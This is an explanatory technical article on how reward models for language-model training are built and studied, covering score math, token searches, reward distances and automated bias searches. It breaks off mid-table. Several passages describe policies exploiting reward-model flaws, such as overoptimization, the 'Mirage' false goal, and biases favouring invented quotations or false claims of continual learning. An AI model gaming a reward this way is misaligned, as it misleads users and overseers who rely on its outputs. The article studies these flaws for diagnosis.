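# How to study a trained reward model: probes, failure modes and testable predictions

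## What a reward model is and what its scores mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or an AI system has marked as better. They then use its scores to train another network, the policy, which is the language model that users talk to. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

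Training uses a second network, the reward model, because nobody can write a formula for a tactful letter, but most people can pick the better of two. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A reward model turns a limited number of these judgements into a function that can score any text, as often as training requires. The function is fixed once the reward model's own training ends, so anyone who has the weights can score a response, change a word and see how the score changes.

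A reward model's score has no natural unit or zero, so reading it like a mark out of ten leads to mistakes.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The team first shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step prevented the overfitting. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the training method had to allow for labels that another person would have reversed.

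The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, does so by treating each preference as a matter of probability. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model then sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. The training loss for a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label it actually received:

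loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose a reward model scores one response 3 and another 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first response 88% of the time, or at odds of about 7.4 to 1. The loss is 0.13 if the rater prefers the first response and 2.13 if the rater prefers the second. In the second case, the gradient on the score difference is also about seven times as strong. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the model orders wrongly or can barely separate.

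The size of the difference between two scores also has a meaning, at least in principle. If three quarters of raters favour one response, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3, about 1.1. But when a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it. The spread of a reward model's scores therefore depends partly on how long and how hard its developers trained it.

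### The scoring head and its variants

The network itself is usually a language model with its last layer swapped. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns the final hidden state, a long list of numbers summarizing the text so far, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The developers of a reward model remove that layer and put a single linear function in its place:

score = w·h + b.

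Here h is the hidden state at the last token of the response, w is a learned vector of the same length, and b is a constant. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes two open reward models. One of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, has 32 layers, and its h has 4,096 entries. The computation in those layers affects the score only through the position of h along one direction, the reward direction w. The constant b cancels when two of the model's scores are compared. Nearly all the other weights in the network start as copies of those in the base model, the language model that the developers built on.

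Some reward models have several labelled heads. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which is built by freezing a trained Bradley-Terry reward model and fitting a new linear layer on top by regression. The fitting takes so little compute that it can run on an ordinary processor. The layer has 19 outputs, one per objective, and a gating network weights them according to the prompt to produce the total score, so ArmoRM has no single reward direction. Nadaf's software uses the mean of the 19 as a substitute, which is reasonable for the total score but can mislead about any one objective.

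The two models also show that a raw score gap means little by itself. On pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, Nadaf found average gaps between preferred and rejected responses of 4.5 to 9.4 units for Skywork, depending on the category, and of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Yet ArmoRM ordered 94.2% of a curated set of test pairs correctly, compared with 93.5% for Skywork. Its gaps would suggest near-guessing if put through the logistic function, but this Bradley-Terry reading does not apply because ArmoRM's outputs come from regression and have their own scale.

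Generative reward models produce the reward signal by writing text, often reasoning before the verdict, whereas discriminative models project a hidden state onto a number (*RRC*, 2026). Generative models therefore have no projection vector w to inspect. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as more accurate but much more computationally intensive.

### How scores steer a policy

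The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unchecked, this drives the policy towards text unlike anything in the preference data, where the scores deserve little trust. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximize, averaged over prompts, is

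expected score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In the InstructGPT work, the penalty was applied at every token to guard against overoptimization, the stage at which scores still rise while true quality falls.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

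optimal policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The proof is short. For a given prompt, the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution above. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Actual training runs stop short of this optimum, but it tells us which properties of the scores can matter.

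Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 3.

| Score of A | Score of B | β | Predicted preference for B | Optimal policy writes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 88% | 65% |
| 11 | 13 | 1 | 88% | 65% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 98% | 93% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 88% | 93% |

In the second row, adding 10 to both scores multiplies both weights by the same factor, which Z(x) divides out. Neither the predicted preference nor the policy changes. In the third row, doubling the scores takes the policy from 65% to 93%. Halving β with the original scores has the same effect, because only the ratio of score to β enters the formula.

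The same formula, read backwards, gives a further kind of reward model. Solving for the score yields

r(x, y) = β log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The rest is an implicit reward. Any policy, together with the reference it came from, defines a score for every response through the log-ratio of the response's probabilities under the two. In the first row of the table, the log-ratio is log(0.65/0.20), or 1.18, for B and log(0.35/0.80), or −0.82, for A. The difference is 2, the same as between the original scores of 1 and 3, but their absolute level is lost.

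Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, puts this log-ratio into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt. Studying an implicit reward requires running two language models, since there is no scoring head to examine.

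### What the data fix, and what the policy feels

Preference data cannot determine the overall level of a reward model's scores on each prompt. The loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves it unchanged. A score of 7 on a cooking question and 3 on a legal one therefore does not mean the cooking answer is better. Differences between scores on the same prompt are safe to measure. OpenAI's team chose a zero point by convention, shifting its scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

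Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still induce different policies. If one model's scores are double the other's, a different β would remove the difference, but some differences remain whatever β is. Suppose the reference policy produces each of three responses a third of the time, and β is 1. If one reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4, the optimal policy produces the best response 94% of the time and the second-best 5%. If another scores them 0, 3 and 4, those shares become 72% and 27%. Changing β rescales all the gaps between scores by the same factor, so no choice of β makes the second model produce the same policy as the first. Best-of-n sampling would pick the same response under both models because they rank the responses identically.

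*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule behind these cases. Ambiguity in the reward function is harmless if every reward function compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended use. True preference probabilities meet this condition for KL-regularized training, because they leave only a constant per prompt undetermined, and that constant doesn't affect the optimal policy. Rankings alone meet it for best-of-n but not for KL-regularized training. However, the rule assumes unlimited data. A real reward model is trained on a finite set of pairs, and it can fit all of them and still be wrong about responses unlike any in the set.

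### What benchmark accuracy measures

Most published comparisons of reward models report accuracy, which measures how well a model ranks responses. In the older and most common form, the test set consists of pairs of responses, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, so random guessing would get about 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished queries from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model earns credit only if it scores the right one highest, so guessing earns 25%. The final score is the unweighted average over the domains. The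 labeling method varies by domain. For example, a program checks whether a response avoids the letter u, while a factual answer receives a label only when two language models agree on it. Accuracy on this benchmark mostly measures agreement with a standard of correctness, and much less with anyone's taste.

A right answer that wins by 0.01 counts as much toward accuracy as one that wins by 10, except in the ties domain. Questions there have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and part of the credit depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. In the other domains, accuracy doesn't reflect the relative sizes of the score gaps, which is how the two policies above differed. Accuracy is also measured on a fixed set of responses, written in this case by 20 language models and some people, while a policy in training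 will soon write different ones. Malik and colleagues themselves advise caution in using accuracy to predict the quality of a trained policy.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the reported results, 84.1%, but it scored 98.4% on focus and 66.3% on precise instruction following. Scores for individual domains are therefore a better guide than the average when choosing a reward model for a particular job.

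### Learned rewards in current training

Reward models are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three: human feedback; verifiable rewards, where a program can check a mathematical answer or a piece of code; and rubrics, where a language model marks a response against explicit criteria and the marks add up to a score. Training recipes published in 2026 tend to use checkers wherever a task allows it. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards its primary stage and applies RLHF later, in a separate stage, to improve instruction following, robustness and interaction quality. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and another model to verify answers in science and mathematics. For tasks whose answers cannot be verified, a generative reward model compares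 each response with a fixed reference response. For agent tasks, language models score searches by entity matching and written reports against a rubric.

For tasks whose answers can't be checked, single-number reward models have become less common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces them entirely with a generative grader, which is the policy itself guided by rubrics. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) also uses a generative model for its RLHF stage. These are a few published recipes, so they show common practice among developers who publish but don't measure how common it is across the field.

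Outside researchers mostly cannot access the production reward models of the large closed laboratories. The evidence for this is indirect. In Malik and colleagues' list of leading graders, the dedicated reward models come from developers such as Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI, while the only entries from Google and Anthropic are general-purpose models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, that the researchers prompted to act as judges. Outside studies use the open models, and extending their findings to closed ones requires an argument by analogy.

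Sometimes the reward model used in training is one that anyone can download. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, takes its reward from the public scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, minus a penalty for length. The developers trained this stage on 75,815 conversational prompts and left out instruction-following and agentic prompts because the reward model could not reliably judge complex constraints. This is consistent with the reward model's scores on RewardBench 2, which are 94% for safety and 50% for precise instruction following.

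## Ranking every one-word answer and measuring distances between reward models

Benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Researchers can also score every possible one-token response, because a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit, comes from a fixed vocabulary small enough to search in full. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Their method, exhaustive token search, needs no test set or human labels, and it finds answers that a benchmark designer would not have thought to include.

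### How the search works

Christian and colleagues started with a prompt that asks for a value judgement in one word, mostly "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They ran the reward model on the prompt with each token in its vocabulary as the response, then ranked the tokens by score. A model based on Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, and one based on Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000. Many of them are fragments of words or computer code, emoji, or blank space.

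Researchers can compare two models with different vocabularies only on the tokens they share. The follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), ranked 85,517 tokens common to Gemma 2 and Llama 3, about a third of Gemma 2's vocabulary and two thirds of Llama 3's. The comparison must also use ranks, because raw scores have no common unit. For example, in the 2025 study, two versions of the same Skywork model gave the shared tokens average scores of −30.4 and −9.3.

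Kendall's τ is the usual measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the share of token pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

Scores can also shift for technical reasons, such as batch size, the number of texts the software processes at once. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, one open model's benchmark result was 0.429, 0.476 or 0.480 with batch sizes of one, two and three respectively. Anyone running a token search should use a fixed batch size and rescore a sample of tokens at a different one to measure the noise. Rank differences no larger than that noise are not meaningful.

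### What ten reward models put first and last

Nine of the ten models came from the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and the tenth was the best two-billion-parameter model on the leaderboard. Six were built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. The ten models included the Skywork 8B model and ArmoRM, both described above.

The clearest contrast is between two models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma 2 2B ranked "LOVE" first, with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" close behind. The one based on Llama 3.2 3B ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked answers included slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code. Christian and colleagues interpret the Gemma-based model's list as a trace of training for harmlessness and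 the Llama-based model's as a trace of training for helpfulness. That is hard to reconcile with the shared preference data, and differences between the base models and their vocabularies seem at least as likely to explain the contrast.

A single question could produce such a contrast by accident, so the 2026 follow-up used 54 prompts, half asking for the best of something and half for the worst. It measured how the models ranked words that psychologists had already sorted into categories. On the "best" prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on the "worst" prompts. The effect was medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Even the Llama-based models had more relationship words (3.67 on average) than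 achievement words (2.33) among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models had five relationship words and no achievement words.

Asking for the best and the worst thing did not produce opposite rankings. Christian and colleagues used a lexicon that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and measured how steeply the scores rose or fell with that rating. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, scores changed more steeply across positive words than across negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it asked for the worst thing, scores changed more steeply across negative words, but in only five of the ten. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. So researchers who use only positive prompts can't reverse the ranking to learn what a model would score as bad.

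Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which is odd for a measure of quality. For "the best thing ever", this association held in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. With the same control, it held in eight models for "the worst thing ever". The evidence for a general bias toward common words is therefore mixed.

### Identity groups and a human baseline

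Some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people. For the greatest-thing prompt, the model based on Llama 3.2 3B gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score out of about 128,000 tokens. This could just mean that the name of any group is a poor answer to the question, though two other results cast some doubt on that explanation.

On the website EloEverything, visitors see two items taken from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices, covering about 7,500 items, and had the reward models score the same items as answers to a similar question. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among the human visitors and 6,591st on average across the models. In several models, the names of ethnic and religious groups also had some of the lowest combined scores over the best-thing and worst-thing prompts. If the models simply scored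 these groups as bad, their names would have scored higher on the worst-thing prompt, so the pattern looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all. The researchers suggest that such words appear disproportionately in responses that raters rejected as unsafe, but this is hard to confirm because the training data is poorly documented.

Some disagreement between the models and the website's visitors is to be expected, because the visitors are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the models did not. On average, a model ordered about 65% of pairs the same way as the human ranking, ignoring ties (τ = 0.29). Although the models all did well on the same benchmark, two models agreed on only about 78% of pairs on average (τ = 0.55). Five of them ranked "Unconditional love" first, while ArmoRM's top item was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

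### The 27% figure

To find out where the disagreements come from, the 2025 study computed τ for every pair of models and tested how well four facts about a pair predicted it: whether the two shared a base model or a developer, and how close they were in size and on the leaderboard. The follow-up reports that the base model accounts for 27% of the variance in rank differences (R² = 0.27).

That 27% is for the base model alone. When Christian and colleagues entered all four facts together, closeness on the leaderboard accounted for almost all of the effect, and the base model's contribution was not significant at the usual threshold. In the best-fitting version, the coefficient was 0.69 for leaderboard closeness and 0.05 for the base model. The sample can't really separate the two, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked second, third and fifth, whereas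 all six Llama-based models had eight billion or fewer and ranked between tenth and twentieth. Ten models also yield only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them. The 27% is best read as a reason to suspect that the base model matters. The follow-up provides stronger evidence from controlled experiments, in which the researchers trained reward models from different base models on identical data.

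### Longer answers

The items from EloEverything average about two words, so they go slightly beyond single tokens. An exhaustive search of longer strings is infeasible because the number of combinations multiplies with every token added. The team instead used an automated search that starts from a given string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score.

Several patterns carried over. Strings of code fragments scored very low whatever the question, and answers that called the question subjective scored high, especially when the question asked for the worst thing. Many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical. The search also showed that single tokens cover little of the score range. In the small Gemma-based model, the best single token scored 4.6, but "LIFE" with a bold marker before it and a full stop after it scored 9.4. In that case, formatting mattered at least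 as much as word choice. This was a demonstration on a handful of strings, and the researchers did not formally test the framing effects or the comparison with people on longer answers.

### From agreement to a distance

Kendall's τ ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It is exactly 1 for the earlier pair of reward models, which scored the three responses (0, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 4), even though their policies differ.

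The Pearson correlation ρ takes the gaps into account. To turn it into a distance, first subtract from every score the model's average score on that prompt, because the offset of each prompt is arbitrary. Then compute ρ between the two models' centred scores, and convert it:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Here is one case with five responses to a single prompt.

| Response | Model A | Model B | A, centred | B, centred | Product |
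|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to 8, and the squares of each centred column add up to 10, so ρ = 8/10 = 0.8. The distance is √(0.2/2) = √0.1, or 0.32. On this scale, 0 means that the scores match after shifting and stretching, 0.71 means no correlation, and 1 means exact reversal. The scale is not linear, so even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. For the three-response example, the correlation is 0.85 and the distance is 0.28.

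With several prompts, skipping the centring can make two models look similar when they rank responses in opposite orders. Suppose model A scores three responses to one prompt 10, 11 and 12, and three responses to another prompt 0, 1 and 2. Model B scores them 12, 11 and 10, and then 2, 1 and 0. The models rank every pair of responses to the same prompt in opposite order. Yet the uncentred correlation is 0.95 and the distance only 0.16, because both models give higher scores to responses to the first prompt. After centring, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

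### EPIC and STARC

This recipe is a special case of a measure from general reinforcement learning, where an agent collects a reward at every step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the measure in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) as an alternative to the standard way of judging a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Training takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. A good result can also hide errors in the reward. If people prefer A to B to C and the learned reward ranks A above C above B, the agent will still go to A, and the error won't show until A is unavailable.

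Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes potential shaping. This is a bonus that the agent gains on entering a state and gives back on leaving it, so it has no effect on which policy is best. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, EPIC replaces the reward R by

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where γ is the discount on future rewards and the capital letters are random draws from chosen distributions of states and actions. EPIC then applies the Pearson distance. When a reward model scores a complete response, the episode has just one step. The formula then amounts to subtracting the average for the prompt and a constant, which is the recipe above. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another case in which EPIC simplifies. There a neural network scores images of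 the state that an agent has reached, and EPIC becomes a plain correlation between the learned and the true reward.

Gleave and colleagues also tried measuring distance by correlating the total rewards of whole episodes. This works if every episode starts in the same state, but if the starting states vary, shaping can make the distance almost any value, as in the two-prompt problem.

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, the true reward lost by optimizing the wrong reward function. For optimal policies, the regret is at most

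16K‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that the policies never take any step more than K times as often as it occurs in the data behind the distance. For a language model this is the sticking point. Any set of test responses omits nearly everything that a policy could write, and if the policy writes something that the set lacks, no finite K exists.

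In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) object that the guarantee covers only optimal policies, whereas real training stops earlier. They prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as they define it. They also criticise Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), a variant that accounts for how the environment moves from state to state, for having no regret bound. Their own family of measures, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is computed in three steps. The first maps all reward functions that differ only in ways that don't affect the ordering of policies onto one representative. The second divides by a norm to remove scale, and the third measures the distance between the results. STARC distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, and any other measure that does both can differ from them only by constant factors.

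For reward models that score complete responses, the gain over EPIC is smaller than it appears. One of the standardizing functions that Skalse and colleagues propose subtracts the expected value under a chosen policy, which with one-step episodes is again an average score for each prompt, taken over that policy's responses. Their bounds also require a norm that gives weight to every possible response. A sample gives no weight to the responses it leaves out, so the bounds aren't guaranteed to hold for a distance estimated from a sample.

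All these measures also discard scale, so two reward models at distance 0 may still need different values of β to produce the same policy.

### The choice of responses

In the table of five responses, the distance between the two models was 0.32. If the test set contained only responses 4 and 5, which both models order the same way, the distance would be 0. With only responses 1 and 2, it would be 1. The models are the same in each case, so a distance means little without a description of the responses used to compute it.

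Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, Mirage, to exploit this. In their simulated maze, an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured how far Mirage and two learned rewards were from the true reward in EPIC distance, using three sets of movements, and then trained a policy on each of the three.

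| Reward function | Distance, random movements | Distance, expert movements | Distance, mixture | True return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward itself gave a return of −5.2. Measured on random or expert movements, Mirage looks like the best of the three reward functions, but it produces by far the worst policy. Only the mixture visits the false goal often enough to expose it. Mirage is an extreme case by design, and for the learned rewards in the experiment, the choice of movements changed the distance by less than a factor of two. But a policy trained on a reward model moves towards whatever scores highest, so it could well find a false goal if there is one. A careful comparison of two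 reward models would report the distance both on ordinary responses and on responses that each model scores unusually high, such as the winners of best-of-n sampling.

A token search weights every token equally. Most tokens are junk that no policy would offer as an answer, so a τ over the whole vocabulary largely measures how two models order junk. Christian and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities as an implicit reward, and junk tokens produced some of the largest differences. They solved it by weighting each token by its average probability under the two models.

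### From one-word scores to a trained policy

Developers trained these models mainly on full responses, so a single token is an unusual input, and its score may reveal little about how the same word counts inside a paragraph. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also distort the rankings. "Felicity" and "sonder" rank near the top for the small Gemma-based model but drop out when the list is limited to tokens the tokenizers share. The same limit changes the lowest-ranked token for the small Llama-based model from a code fragment to "homosexual".

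A trained policy doesn't simply write what scores highest, because its output also depends on the reference policy. The small Gemma-based model scored "love" and "sonder" almost equally, at 4.34 and 4.22. If the reference policy answers "love" 20% of the time and "sonder" once in a million, then with β at 1 the optimal policy will write "love" more than 200,000 times as often. A very low score can also matter little if the reference policy hardly ever writes the word. Christian and colleagues say they do not know how their findings interact with the pretrained model and the KL penalty during training. The follow-up describes the difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models as showing up in the behaviour of trained language models, but its evidence for the ten models is their top-scoring tokens, and no policy was trained against any of the ten.

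## Changing one attribute at a time and searching for unknown biases

A policy writes whole answers, so a study of its reward model also has to find out which features of a full response change the score. The most direct way is to score a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. The attribute can be anything a reader could check for, such as bold text, a cheerful opening or an invented quotation.

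*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why comparing the average scores of existing responses with and without the attribute is unreliable, though easier than changing the attribute. For example, if the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typos, the comparison would show an effect of sentiment even in a reward model that reacts only to typos.

### Adding a fixed sentence

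The simplest pairs need no rewriting. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement such as "I am a woman." in front of a response and changed nothing else. They call any resulting shift in a model's preferences prefix bias. They mainly studied a reward model they trained from Llama 2 7B on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum, using upvotes as a proxy for preferences. Unlike the models described so far, it takes both responses as input at once and scores them as a pair.

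The first test compares the same response under two prefixes. A model unaffected by the prefix would choose each one half the time. This model chose "I am a woman." over "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and over no prefix about 99% of the time. It chose "I am black." over "I am white." 79% of the time.

The second test puts the prefixes on responses of different quality. Without prefixes, the model picked the answer with more upvotes 79% of the time. That figure fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman." and rose by 9 when only the better answer did. The prefix therefore affected scores enough to reverse many rankings. A model that always chooses the same prefix might do so by a margin too small to have this effect.

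Kumar and colleagues found strong reactions to the gender prefixes with all seven base models they tried on this data. People seldom open legal advice with such a prefix, so the test measures sensitivity and doesn't predict what a policy would write.

### Bias strength

Counting wins discards the size of the effect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead define a reward model's bias strength towards an attribute A as

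bias strength = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)],

taken over prompts x and over the counterfactual pairs for each prompt. If three pairs score 5 and 3, 2 and 2, and 4 and 3 with and without the attribute, the differences are 2, 0 and 1, and the bias strength is 1. Like any raw score gap, a bias strength can't be compared directly between reward models.

A good reward model should favour correct answers, so a positive strength isn't necessarily a fault. Wang and colleagues therefore showed the same pairs to a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and recorded the win rate of the version with the attribute, counting a tie as half a win. They call an attribute a bias if its strength is above zero and its win rate is below 0.5.

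### What else changes in a rewrite

Few attributes can be added to a response by inserting a fixed sentence. For the rest, Wang and colleagues had language models rewrite the responses, telling them to change as little as possible, keep the length and tone, and leave existing mistakes alone. But rewriters don't always follow such instructions. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whichever attribute they asked it to change. A reward model that penalizes typos will then seem to favour whatever attribute the rewrite added.

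In their correction, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), the rewriter flips the attribute and then flips it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites. Suppose the attribute actually raises the reward by 1 point, and the original contains typos that lower the reward by 0.5 points and that any rewrite removes.

| Original response | Score of original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, original against rewrite | Effect, rewrite against rewrite |
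|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the attribute | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Has the attribute | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Comparing a rewrite with the original overstates the effect when the rewriter adds the attribute and understates it when the rewriter removes the attribute. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1 in both cases, because neither contains typos. Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such comparisons is an unbiased estimate if the unintended changes have the same distribution in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. A rewriter that tidied the formatting only when making a response more positive would break the first assumption and leave the estimate biased.

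Wang and colleagues rewrote each response only once. Most of their sampled responses lacked the attributes in question, so to save money they used the original as the version without the attribute. This is the case in the first row of the table, where any general polish added by the rewriter counts in the attribute's favour. Their main safeguard is to use three rewriters from different companies, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, because a side effect peculiar to one of them shouldn't appear with the others. This exposed a discrepancy on prompts asking for TikTok ideas, where long multi-sentence bullet points had a strength of 6.37 with one rewriter and only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. But it can't expose a side effect common to all three, such as smoothing clumsy prose.

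Length is especially hard to hold fixed. In one published pair, the original is a five-word refusal to explain how to sneak into a concert. The rewrite adds a sentence about the mistakes that get people caught, which brings it to 29 words. About half of the 15 pairs that Wang and colleagues print start from a similarly short refusal, so part of what they measured could be a preference for anything longer than a bare refusal. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the same refusals would show how much of the result that preference explains.

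### An automated search

Counterfactual pairs can only test attributes that somebody has already thought of. Wang and colleagues built a search that also proposes the attributes. It needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights, and it handles one kind of prompt at a time. The team wrote 20 topics by hand, including medical questions, requests for a workplace email and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. Language models then wrote the prompts for each topic.

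First, six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers. Another language model then receives several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes attributes that could explain the differences. The researchers reverse the scores first, so this model has to explain what the low-scoring answers have in common. This steers the proposals towards features that look like flaws. The instructions don't mention reward model biases, because mentioning them might lead the language model to list the well-known ones.

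After merging near-duplicates, the search starts with a pool of about 64 attributes and improves it over five rounds. In each round, it measures every candidate's bias strength and judge win rate on a small batch of prompts and keeps the best candidates. From the second round on, a language model writes four variations of each remaining attribute before the measurements are made.

The best candidates are hard to choose because the search wants both a high strength and a low win rate. Suppose candidate A has a strength of 2 and a win rate of 0.4, B has 1 and 0.1, and C has 0.8 and 0.3. B is better than C on both measures, so the search can drop C. It keeps A and B because each is better than the other on one measure. Candidates that no other beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and the search keeps the candidates nearest to it.

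The researchers then tested up to ten final candidates per topic on held-out prompts with all three rewriters. An attribute passed only if it had a positive strength and a win rate below 0.5, and both results stayed significant after correction for the number of attributes tested. The researchers then removed duplicates and attributes they didn't think people would mind, and tested the rest on a third set of prompts not used in the search.

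### What the search found in a leading reward model

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in the RewardBench 2 results described earlier. The search found 17 candidates across seven of the 20 topics. In the final test, ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge, where the effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. Six of the ten appear below, with the range across rewriters.

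| Attribute | Kind of prompt | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Opinions on politics | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's consciousness | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
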